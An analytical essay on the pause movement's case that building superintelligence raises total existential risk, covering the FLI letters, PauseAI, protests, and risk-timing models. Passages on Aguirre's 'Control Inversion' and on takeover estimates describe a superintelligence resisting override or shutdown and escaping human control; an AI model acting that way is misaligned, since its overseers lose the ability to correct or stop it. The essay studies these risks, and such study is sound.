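# Pause advocates' case that building superintelligence raises total existential risk

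## Who the pause advocates are and what their statements claim

Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies have made it their goal. Pause advocates and some of their opponents agree that it could cause human extinction. These opponents say humanity should build it anyway, because it would protect against pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. Pause advocates answer that building it under present conditions would add more danger than it removes.

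Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Total risk is that chance from all causes, including AI. Background risk is the part that comes from causes other than superintelligence, and it accumulates every year that humanity is exposed to it. Transition risk is the one-time danger of building and launching superintelligence. It depends heavily on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers and users intend.

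Replacing a house's old wiring illustrates how these terms fit together. Suppose the old wiring has a 1-in-200 chance each year of burning the house down, or about 14 per cent over thirty years. This is the background risk. An electrician offers to replace everything this week. The new wiring would be safe, but the work itself could start a fire, which is the transition risk. The electrician's skill represents alignment. The family should accept if the work carries a 5 per cent chance of disaster, but keep the old wiring if the chance is 25 per cent. Pause advocates would instead wait for an electrician who knows how to do the job. Waiting two years exposes the family to about one percentage point of background risk. That is worthwhile if the delay reduces the danger of the work from 25 per cent to 2, but it gains nothing if no better electrician comes.

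### From an essay to a six-month halt

At the end of 2022, few people who worried about AI were publicly arguing for slowing it down. Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at the group AI Impacts, published *Let's think about slowing down AI* on 22 December. She complained that her colleagues would attempt almost anything in technical alignment, however hard, but dismissed restraint as hopeless without much thought. By "slowing down" she meant anything from a general fall in funding to halting whole categories of work until there was strong confidence in their safety. She could "go either way" on whether any near-term intervention was a good idea, though she tentatively guessed that some were, and she mainly wanted people to think about it.

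Most of the essay is a reply to reasons for not slowing down. Grace lists ten of them, three from the blogger Scott Alexander and seven that she had heard elsewhere. One of the seven is that advanced AI would help so much with other existential risks that it would lower existential risk overall. This is the whole case for building, in one line, and Grace never answers it directly. A footnote explains that she had not heard it lately and that views might have changed. As an older example she quotes Nick Beckstead, who argued in 2015 that the sooner advanced AI arrives, the less time the world spends exposed to other dangers. (Beckstead is also among the people she thanks for discussion.)

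Grace's essay does not rebut the protective argument, so it is a mistake to cite it as a rebuttal. She had promised to address only some of the objections, so the omission is not a concession. She mostly discusses arms races, which she models as simple games, and whether coordination is possible. She comes closest to an answer when she remarks that narrower AI might deliver much of the hoped-for medicine, but there she is thinking of longevity rather than extinction. Direct answers came later, mostly from other people.

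Three months after the essay, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). FLI, a think tank that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

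The letter is dated 22 March 2023. When the press began covering it a week later, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories. The total reached 27,565 by 5 May and later rose to 31,810. The Future of Life Institute's list begins with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the economist Daron Acemoglu also signed, as did three research scientists at DeepMind, one of the laboratories the letter addressed. At least four of the people Grace had thanked in December signed too, including Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director.

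The six-month length appears to have been based more on politics than on any estimate of how long alignment would take. The Future of Life Institute argued in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It admitted that the governance measures in the letter would "undoubtedly take longer" and hoped that a pause would build the political will for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about extinction from AI since the early 2000s, refused to sign. Writing in TIME on 29 March, he called a six-month moratorium better than none but said that the letter asked for too little. He thought the danger lay in what happens once AI becomes smarter than humans, and that a laboratory might cross that line without noticing.

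The letter says almost nothing about dangers other than AI. It warns of propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization", but does not mention pandemics or nuclear war, or use the word "extinction". It mentions gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, only in a footnote, as one of the technologies that society has already paused. The signatories endorsed a claim about the risks of AI that does not compare them with the risks AI might remove.

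Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, a network of volunteers around a small non-profit, in 2023 to carry the demand to the public and to governments. It announced its first protest, outside OpenAI, on 5 May of that year. In its October 2024 proposal, PauseAI (2024) dropped the fixed term and asked for a halt on training anything stronger than GPT-4 until people can build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. Every member state of the United Nations would sign a treaty to that effect. A new agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would have to approve large training runs and the release of new models. PauseAI also went well beyond the FLI letter by stating that alignment may prove unsolvable, and that nobody should ever train such systems if it does.

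The organisation does not want to ban all AI. Its 2024 proposal exempts narrow AI, meaning AI built for a limited range of tasks, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. According to PauseAI's *FAQ*, almost all AI that existed when it was written would stay legal. That assurance is out of date, since the leading companies' general models passed GPT-4 long ago. This may be why PauseAI (2025) no longer named GPT-4 in its headline demand and referred instead to "the most powerful general AI systems".

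PauseAI's best-known argument compares developing AI to boarding a new aeroplane. PauseAI reports in its FAQ that AI researchers in general put the chance of a very bad outcome, such as extinction, at about 14 per cent on average, with a median of 5 per cent. It then asks whether you would board an aeroplane if its engineers gave it a 14 per cent chance of crashing. Using the mean instead of the much lower median makes the question sound more alarming, though few people would board at 5 per cent either. A more serious weakness, for the question of total risk, is that a passenger who refuses to fly stays safe, whereas people who want to build superintelligence deny that humanity would be safe without it.

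### The extinction statement and its signatories

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the most famous warning of 2023, is not part of the case for a pause, because it does not call for a halt, a treaty or a limit on training. Its single sentence states that the world should make it a priority to reduce the chance of AI causing human extinction, as it should with pandemics and nuclear war.

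Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, as did three chief executives whose companies went on training stronger models: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, lists these three first among its notable signatories. In it, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, asks for guardrails, new institutions and international cooperation like that on nuclear weapons, but does not ask anyone to stop developing AI.

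PauseAI thinks the companies signed because they know the danger is real. That may well be right, but it does not make them allies of the pause advocates. PauseAI itself says OpenAI's strategy is based on the belief that a pause is impossible and that OpenAI must reach superintelligence first.

Among the movement's usual reference texts, only the Statement on AI Risk lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and it does not address how the three dangers affect each other. Someone who expects superintelligence to prevent pandemics could sign it as comfortably as someone who wants to prohibit superintelligence. The signatures are good evidence that many leading researchers and executives take extinction from AI seriously, but they are not evidence of what those people think about total risk.

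### A prohibition with two conditions

The next large statement from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the thirty-word *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would end only once scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it. FLI launched the statement on 22 October 2025, as The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* confirms. FLI's site dates the launch release, Chase Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), to 27 March 2026, but the release is about the same initiative.

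The backers were a much stranger mix than in 2023. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed beside Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. In a poll FLI released at the same time, 64 per cent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said that 95 per cent "don't want a race to superintelligence", a figure he seems to have reached by subtracting the 5 per cent who supported the status quo of unregulated development. The 64 per cent figure is sounder, because those people endorsed something close to the first condition.

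The signatories do not all want the same future. Moore called superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary", and seems to want the prohibition to be permanent. Bengio granted that frontier AI could unlock solutions to major global challenges and spoke of how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", so he sees the prohibition as a way to build it later and properly. The statement's wording is compatible with both positions, which helps to explain the breadth of the coalition. The statement also leaves open whether humanity should eventually use superintelligence against its other dangers. In the release, FLI offered controllable AI tools for health, energy and education as the alternative, but did not address whether such tools could provide the same protection.

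Between 2023 and 2025, the demand changed in two ways. First, conditions replaced a fixed term. FLI's earlier letter mainly asked for a six-month pause, though it also said that powerful systems should be developed only once "their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable". PauseAI made safety and democratic control its conditions, and the two conditions in the 2025 statement closely resemble them. Second, the target moved further into the future, from the next training run after GPT-4 to superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, concluded that any reasonable version of the prohibition would hardly affect AI development for the next few years. He read the statement as a shared position, with the policy still to be worked out.

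Replacing a fixed term with conditions makes the total-risk objection harder to dismiss. A six-month halt prolongs humanity's exposure to background risk by at most a little over six months, which adds little risk on almost any estimate. A prohibition that waits for scientific consensus has no time limit, and if consensus never forms, the background risk continues indefinitely. Russell denied that the statement was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", describing it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the intention, but in practice the length of the delay depends on how hard alignment turns out to be.

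### The movement in late 2026

The statement had 32,214 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it in its first days. Its own site has since shown more than double that number, 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. FLI's list of open letters shows 134,015. These two later counts conflict, so the true figure is uncertain.

The coalition has also widened to include groups with concerns other than extinction. FLI, PauseAI and the campaign group ControlAI all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March, along with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. FLI's summary of the declaration contrasts AI that replaces people and concentrates power with AI that strengthens human abilities and communities. Many of these organisations would have reasons to oppose the AI companies even if the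 extinction risk were zero, so their support is weak evidence of how they would weigh one existential risk against another.

Street protests for a pause started small and later grew quickly. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, recalled that only he and one other person attended the group's first demonstration, in 2023. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that campaigners gathered outside Downing Street in September 2026 after an Anthropic researcher warned of a greater than 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a decade. Tom Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026) reported tens of thousands of new sign-ups within days. Miller told Foot that 10 per cent was "somewhat optimistic" without a pause.

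On 21 November PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* put the crowd at about a thousand, while Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reported hundreds. A similar march in February had drawn a little over 300. The organisers called for an international treaty to halt the training of the most advanced models, as PauseAI had in 2024. One marcher compared the proposal to the worldwide ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

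## Weighing the risk of building superintelligence against the risk of waiting

Whether an international halt of the kind the London marchers want would lower total risk depends on the annual background risk, the transition risk if someone launched superintelligence today, and how quickly that risk would fall while people waited. Both sides can use this calculation, but they disagree about the numbers, and the rate of decline is the hardest to estimate.

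### What a year of speed is worth

In GiveWell's *Differential technological development*, a 2015 post on the charity evaluator's blog, Nick Beckstead put numbers on the argument that Grace quoted from him. The numbers came from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute organised. The median participant gave a 19 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 points from advanced AI. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100. He assumed that safely developed AI would make the other risks negligible for the remaining years.

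On these assumptions, each year of speed-up removes about 0.16 percentage points of non-AI risk. Going a year faster therefore lowers total risk unless it raises AI risk from 5 per cent to more than about 5.16 per cent, a relative increase of 3.3 per cent.

Beckstead's own example narrowly favours speed. In it, 20 more years of safety research would halve AI risk, from 5 per cent to 2.5. Each year of haste would then add 0.125 percentage points of AI risk and remove 0.16 points of other risk. If the same research halved a larger AI risk, each year of it would reduce risk by more, and waiting would be safer once the initial AI risk exceeded about 6.6 per cent. Beckstead himself concluded only that the net effect of faster progress was unclear.

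The model's result depends on the ratio of AI risk to all other risk. If the two are equal, speeding up AI by a year is worthwhile only if it raises AI risk by less than 1.2 per cent of its value. If AI risk is ten times as large, the threshold falls to 0.12 per cent. Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, commented under the post that his own ratio was close to ten, so under the model he should still oppose speeding up AI. A ratio of ten is incompatible with the conference's 14 per cent for other dangers, since AI risk would then be 140 per cent, but it fits a belief such as 20 per cent for AI and 2 per cent for everything else. Tomasik accepted that superhuman AI was more likely to reduce other catastrophic risks than increase them, but he rejected the conclusion because he thought AI was a much larger danger.

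Beckstead had little confidence in the conference's figures, and GiveWell guessed that the survey had attracted unusually worried people. The 5 per cent estimate for AI also presumably depended on an assumed arrival date and amount of preparation, which makes it awkward to use for estimating how a different date would change the risk. Other dangers will not be spread evenly over the century either. If advanced AI is due in 2050 and atomically precise manufacturing in 2060, bringing AI forward does nothing to reduce the risks of that manufacturing. Delaying AI by less than ten years would not increase those risks, but a longer delay would.

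### How long to wait

Beckstead deliberately did not model how much AI risk would rise if AI came sooner, because he could not think of a simple and reasonable way to do it. A later model represents this with a single number, the annual rate at which transition risk falls. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), an economics paper on pacing AI, credits the model's central condition to Binder (2021) and Bostrom (2026). Bostrom's version counts the life expectancy of people already alive.

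Let b be the background risk per year, r the transition risk today, and k the yearly rate at which transition risk falls. If humanity launches superintelligence after t years, it has to survive the wait and then the launch:

chance of coming through = e^(−bt) × (1 − r·e^(−kt))

Suppose the transition risk is r, a year of waiting removes a fraction k of that risk, and the chance of dying during that year is b. Another year of waiting then reduces the transition risk by about k × r. It also lowers the chance of a good outcome by about b × (1 − r), because dying during the wait only loses something if the launch would have gone well. The two effects are equal when r is b/(k + b), so humanity should wait while the transition risk is above that level and launch once it falls below.

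If background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and transition risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to build superintelligence is when transition risk reaches about 1 per cent. If transition risk starts at 10 per cent, this means waiting about 23 years, which raises the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe from 90 per cent to about 97 per cent. Most of the gain comes early, with the chance reaching 95 per cent after ten years. But if transition risk falls by only 0.1 per cent a year, building immediately is better than waiting whenever transition risk is 50 per cent or lower. With the same 10 per cent starting risk, a ten-year wait then lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 90 per cent to 89.2 per cent.

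Rearranging the formula gives the slowest rate of safety progress that would justify waiting another year. The table gives this rate as the percentage of the transition risk removed each year.

| Transition risk today | Background risk 0.01% a year | Background risk 0.1% a year | Background risk 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.9% | 99% |
| 5% | 0.19% | 1.9% | 19% |
| 10% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 9% |
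| 25% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Across most of this table, modest progress in safety research is enough to support the pause advocates' conclusion. Someone who puts transition risk at 10 per cent and background risk at 0.1 per cent should favour waiting if they believe that safety research removes more than about a hundredth of the transition risk each year. The case for building soon holds only if transition risk is small, background risk is large, or safety research achieves almost nothing.

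A constant rate of progress is a strong assumption. Safety research might yield nothing for ten years and then a breakthrough, in which case a rule based only on the next year's progress would lead to launching too early. The model also leaves out who decides. A government that fears for its own survival in a nuclear war might put its background risk at 1 per cent a year, and would then launch at a transition risk of 9 per cent, long before humanity as a whole should. This is a reason to prefer a treaty over each country's own judgement.

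In the model, if background risk never drops below some fixed level, humanity should eventually launch superintelligence however dangerous it is, because endless exposure to that risk makes extinction certain. This conflicts with PauseAI's position that nobody should ever build superintelligence if alignment proves unsolvable. PauseAI can reply that people may find other ways to reduce background risk. It can also reply that at a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has an even chance of lasting about 700 years, and the model gives no value to the lives people would live in that time.

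Some supporters of PauseAI argue from expected value instead. A 2024 version assumes a 50 per cent chance of a good outcome if superintelligence arrives by 2034, a 70 per cent chance if it arrives in 2100, and a loss of 1 per cent of the value of success from the 66-year delay. Waiting then has an expected value of about 69 per cent of the value of success without delay, against 50 per cent for building by 2034. The argument's proponent doubted that any reasonable numbers would reverse this result, but that is too confident. As one critic pointed out, the calculation leaves out the possibility that civilisation collapses in the meantime. At Beckstead's 0.16 points a year, 66 years of background risk would cut the 69 to about 62, which still favours waiting. However, if the delay raised the chance of success by less than about seven points, instead of the assumed 20, it would do more harm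 than good.

### The danger of standing still

These calculations treat background risk as coming from pandemics, wars and similar threats. In Gan's model, by contrast, the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and part of the danger comes from models already in use. A pause stops the danger of training stronger systems, but existing ones keep running and still pose a risk.

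In Gan's model, each month of a pause reduces the danger by m × A − w, where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the danger that still lies ahead, and w is the monthly danger from current models. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero, and the pause only adds exposure to the danger from current models.

Gan illustrates this with a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A twelve-month pause at the start, with the usual effort on safety, cuts that chance to 40 per cent. If the company also moves the computing power freed by the pause into safety research, the chance falls to 15 per cent. Towards the end of the 18 months, a pause stops helping because the current model is already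 dangerous and there is little development left to make safer.

The scenario supports pausing early, if at all. It is not evidence that a pause would work, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that the model would reproduce the AI Futures Project's 40 per cent. With the resulting value, a single year of ordinary research removes about 64 per cent of all later danger, which is very optimistic compared with the 10 per cent a year in the worked case above. Gan calls the figures the implications of other people's judgements rather than estimates, and notes that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes.

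### Where the estimates come from

Pause advocates usually say that AI is the largest existential risk, and it ranks first in the best-known comparison. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. His total was 1 in 6, so he thought AI was about one and a half times as dangerous as all the other risks combined, far below Tomasik's figure of ten.

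The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, produced much lower numbers. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38 per cent for extinction from AI by 2100, and 1 per cent for extinction from any cause. The tournament's subject experts gave 3 per cent and 6 per cent. The superforecasters were far less worried about AI, but also about other risks, and Beckstead's model depends only on the ratio between the two. On the superforecasters' figures, a ten-year delay would still lower total risk if it cut AI risk by more than about a fifth. However, the risk at stake would be so small that any other drawback of a pause could easily outweigh it.

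More recent estimates for AI alone vary widely. Gan cites a 25 per cent estimate from Samotsvety Forecasting for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, and medians of 5 to 10 per cent from surveys of AI researchers. At the high end, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view that extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton giving 10 per cent over 20 years on one occasion and more than 50 per cent, with no time limit, on another.

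The warnings of autumn 2026 came from people with closer knowledge of the technology. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and whose statement brought campaigners to Downing Street. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote him admitting that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to find one. In *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, Maxwell (2026) reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and worries about future AI that improves itself.

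In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent and called for a pause now. He did not claim the number was precise, and said it reflects how many basic questions about AI remain open.

If alignment is very hard, transition risk is high, which favours waiting, but research may also reduce that risk slowly, which weakens the case for waiting. The first effect is usually stronger. With Irving's figure of 50 per cent for transition risk and a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, waiting lowers total risk as long as research removes more than a thousandth of the transition risk each year.

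An outside review of Anthropic supports Hubinger's distinction between present and future systems. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Writing in October for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, they thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. A superintelligence would by definition lack those limits. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it.

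The finding also bears on timing, because if today's models pose little danger, pausing at their level carries little risk, which in Gan's terms means that w is small. But w may not stay small. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

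There are good reasons to distrust the higher estimates. People often go into AI safety because they are already worried, so a high figure from a safety team partly reflects who chose to work there. VandeHei and Allen report that critics also accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that protects them from competitors. That motive doesn't explain Jacob Coxon's warning well, since he resigned from Anthropic to give it. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* reports a more measured criticism from security experts, who think the recorded incidents call for tighter oversight rather than panic.

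Surveys of AI researchers are less affected by this kind of selection, and pause advocates can make the case for waiting from them. At 5 per cent transition risk and 0.1 per cent background risk, waiting breaks even if safety research removes about 2 per cent of the transition risk a year. Pause advocates therefore do not need to lead with Irving's 50 per cent figure.

All these figures are guesses, as sceptics point out. VandeHei and Allen, who take the insiders' warnings seriously, also call them "impossible to validate or appraise". But estimates of the chance of extinction from a pandemic or a nuclear war are guesses too. Anyone who rejects the AI estimates for this reason must also reject the estimates of background risk, and with them the claim that building superintelligence would lower total risk. Irving argues that people have to act without settling these disagreements, because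 they will not be settled until it is too late to change course. The mathematician Timothy Gowers responds more cautiously to the same uncertainty in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He says he does not know how worried to be, and joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute partly for that reason.

### What the extra time would buy

The result of this arithmetic depends mostly on how fast transition risk falls, for which advocates have arguments but no measurements. Grace gave four reasons why even a couple of years' delay would be worthwhile. First, safety and policy work would continue, and each year of delay provides eight billion person-years, of which only a tiny part has to be useful. Second, relations between countries change often, so a treaty that is impossible now may become possible. Third, public opinion can move fast, as it did in February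 2020 at the start of the Covid pandemic, and one year's delay might lead to several more. Fourth, unforeseen things happen, and it is better to face doom after some of them than today.

The first reason is the strongest because it describes work that people are already doing. The two about politics could support either side. Beckstead suggested the opposite in 2015, saying that people were particularly likely to put safety first in a stable and peaceful world and that later conditions might be worse. Grace's last reason persuades only people who already think doom is likely, since random events can also do damage when things are going well.

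Grace also conceded that safety research may work better on more advanced AI. If so, and if the world can delay AI for only a limited time, it might do best to save the delay for later. In Gan's model, the best time to begin a twelve-month pause moves from the start of the 18 months to just after month nine if safety research becomes three times as productive over that period and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end. Waiting until then, rather than pausing immediately, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30 per cent to 27 per cent.

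## Replies to the claim that superintelligence would protect humanity from other dangers

The case for building superintelligence soon depends on an assumption in Beckstead's model that a safely built one would make other existential risks negligible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in 2002, when he argued that it would be good to have superintelligence early because it would diminish other existential risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he wrote that an aligned superintelligence could counter new bioweapons, help countries avoid war, advise on global decisions, and stabilize trends that might otherwise derail humanity's future.

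Bostrom also expects background risk to grow as other powerful technologies emerge. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, for whom refusing surgery is dangerous too, whereas PauseAI uses the analogy of boarding a dangerous aeroplane.

### How superintelligence might protect people

Bostrom gives little detail about mechanisms, which would differ from one danger to another. In an engineered pandemic, a superintelligence might recognise the new pathogen from the first few cases and design a vaccine within hours, but the disease would keep spreading while factories were built and the vaccine was tested. Bostrom similarly notes that medical discoveries made by the systems that come just before superintelligence would still have to go through clinical trials and then reach the whole world. Much of the protection, such as cheap equipment for detecting pathogens and cleaning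 indoor air, would therefore have to be in place before an attack.

Nuclear war has no comparable technical remedy. A superintelligence might help leaders recognise a false alarm, predict how an enemy would respond to a threat, or find an arms agreement both sides could verify, but only if leaders on both sides trusted the system. It might also disable the weapons without anyone's consent, which would prevent nuclear war by taking power away from every nuclear state.

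A superintelligence could most obviously help with climate change by developing cheap clean energy, perhaps from fusion. Speed matters less here, because the damage builds up over decades. Ord put the existential risk from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century, the same as for nuclear war. A superintelligence could also defend against cyberattacks by repairing flaws in software before attackers found them, or by rewriting it so that people could prove mathematically that it was secure.

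The best argument that superintelligence would protect humanity is that it would work against dangers nobody has thought of. Governments can prepare for pandemics because they know what a pandemic is, but they cannot stockpile remedies against a technology that does not exist yet. The order of events also matters, because if superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help manage whatever follows. If another technology capable of ending civilisation comes first, humanity has to survive both that technology and the later transition to superintelligence.

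### Protection depends on alignment

All the benefits on Bostrom's list require the superintelligence to be aligned. A misaligned one would protect nobody, so pause advocates multiply the benefit of an aligned one by the chance of building it.

Suppose that other dangers carry a 10 per cent existential risk over the next century, and that an aligned superintelligence would remove all of it. Building superintelligence immediately is then safer than going the century without it, as long as the existential risk from building it is below 10 per cent. If it would remove only half of the other risk, the limit falls to about 5.3 per cent. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence could prevent nuclear war, for example, should accept less risk in building it.

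Pause advocates are right to multiply the value of superintelligence's protection by the chance that the launch succeeds, but Beckstead and Bostrom already do this, and the formula for how long to wait includes the same step. The reply therefore defeats a careless version of the protective argument, in which people list the benefits of an aligned system without asking how likely they are to get one. Against the careful version, the reply amounts to a claim that the transition to superintelligence carries a high risk.

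Aguirre, FLI's executive director, goes further in *Control Inversion* (2025), arguing that superintelligence would take power away from the people who build it instead of giving them more. He defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He thinks that on the current path, people could not keep this control over a superintelligence. If it resisted, they would face a faster and more capable strategist. Even if it were perfectly aligned, they could not follow its reasoning well enough for their control to be meaningful. Competition would also push companies and countries to delegate more and more decisions.

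Aguirre illustrates the difference in speed with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's rate. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, almost seventeen days pass at the company. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes how well-meaning staff would then find ways around the executive so that the company could run at its own speed. Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, one of the companies trying to build such systems, found the analogy "quite persuasive".

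This argument counts especially against the hope that superintelligence would prevent wars by giving advice. Aguirre argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that calling it advice is disingenuous when the adviser is far more powerful than the people it advises and they cannot understand its reasons. The argument also counts against any government's plan to build superintelligence first for protection against its rivals. Aguirre expects the first builder to control it only briefly, if at all.

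However, something people do not control can still protect them, as parents protect their children. Aguirre separates control from alignment, and grants that a superintelligence might treat people well even though the future would belong to it. His argument therefore does not refute Bostrom's claim, which is about an aligned system, but it does make acting on that claim riskier. If nobody can override a superintelligence, nobody can correct a mistake in its goals, so its alignment has to be right from the start and stay right.

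Aguirre's *Control Inversion* leaves open a technical route to controlled superintelligence through gradual increases in the capability of formally verified systems (systems mathematically proven to have certain properties). He says this would require an almost complete reversal of current priorities. His position supports a long pause better than a permanent ban.

### What less powerful tools could do

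If people can get protection from other dangers without superintelligence, they have less reason to risk building it. Grace suggested that developers could concentrate on medical systems instead of general agents. Aguirre develops the idea much further. He sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman capability, and he would allow many systems that lack at least one of these properties.

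His "Tool AI" includes narrow AI as well as general systems that answer questions without acting on their own, and combinations of smaller systems that people can monitor. In his view, medicine does not need a server farm of digital geniuses, because the world already has millions of biologists, chemists and medical researchers who would make good use of better tools. Useful tools can also be small. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, used about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4.

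The Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) also says that the vast majority of AI's benefits do not require superintelligence. Its examples include cures for diseases, a tutor for every child and clean energy. These would mainly improve life, and only some would make extinction less likely. AI tools short of superintelligence therefore have to be judged against each danger separately. They look promising for vaccines, clean energy and cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, Aguirre proposes a national effort to rewrite existing software so that people can verify it is secure. The tools offer much less against nuclear war, where protection still comes mainly from deterrence and treaties.

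Opponents can reply that narrow tools are dangerous too. A program that helps design a vaccine may also help design a pathogen, and Bostrom warns that specialised AI could spread the ability to make new and more lethal bioweapons. A pause aimed at general AI would not address this danger, and the exemptions in PauseAI's proposal preserve some harmful tools along with the useful ones.

Aguirre concedes much of this. He asks whether people could manage such powerful tools and answers "a clear...maybe". Today, he points out, someone who wants a new chemical weapon has to find a team of chemists, pay them and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. With an AI tool, that person could get the same skill without having to persuade anyone. Aguirre therefore wants strong limits on which systems companies may release publicly. He also admits that greatly increasing one of his three properties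 tends to increase the others, so a system built as a tool may not remain one.

He also called tools probably manageable only on the condition that they stayed comparable to the most advanced systems of March 2025, when he wrote. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, so his assurance does not cover them.

Another objection is that wars start because countries fail to cooperate, and better tools may not help them do so. But an international pause would itself require the United States and China, among others, to sign a treaty and let each other check compliance. Countries that managed this would probably be better at handling other dangers too. Grace notes that the world has already coordinated on some impressive things, including nuclear non-proliferation. This reply answers only part of the objection, because a world that could pause AI might still be unable to disarm. According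 to Aguirre, the specialised hardware for AI is relatively easy to monitor because only a handful of companies make it. Nuclear weapons already exist, and their owners consider them essential.

Tools only have to keep background risk low during the pause, not match everything superintelligence could do. The Future of Life Institute calls for a moratorium on superintelligence of at least 15 years. Over 15 years, a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to about 1.5 per cent, while a risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to about 14 per cent. Aguirre argues that waiting is much better than rushing, because almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits later, whereas a failed launch could end everything. His argument holds only if civilisation survives the wait, which is why the tools matter.

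### More dangerous before it gets safer

Even if superintelligence would eventually make the world safer, the systems built before it may first make the world more dangerous. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks people focus too much on AI escaping control. He argued in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. Alignment alone does not solve this problem, because a system that reliably does what its users intend will also help users who intend mass murder.

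Aguirre likewise expects AI to give terrorists and hostile states more ability to attack without giving everyone else a matching ability to defend. He also doubts that a major power would do nothing while a rival approached a decisive military advantage. If he is right, the race to build superintelligence could cause the kind of war that superintelligence is supposed to prevent.

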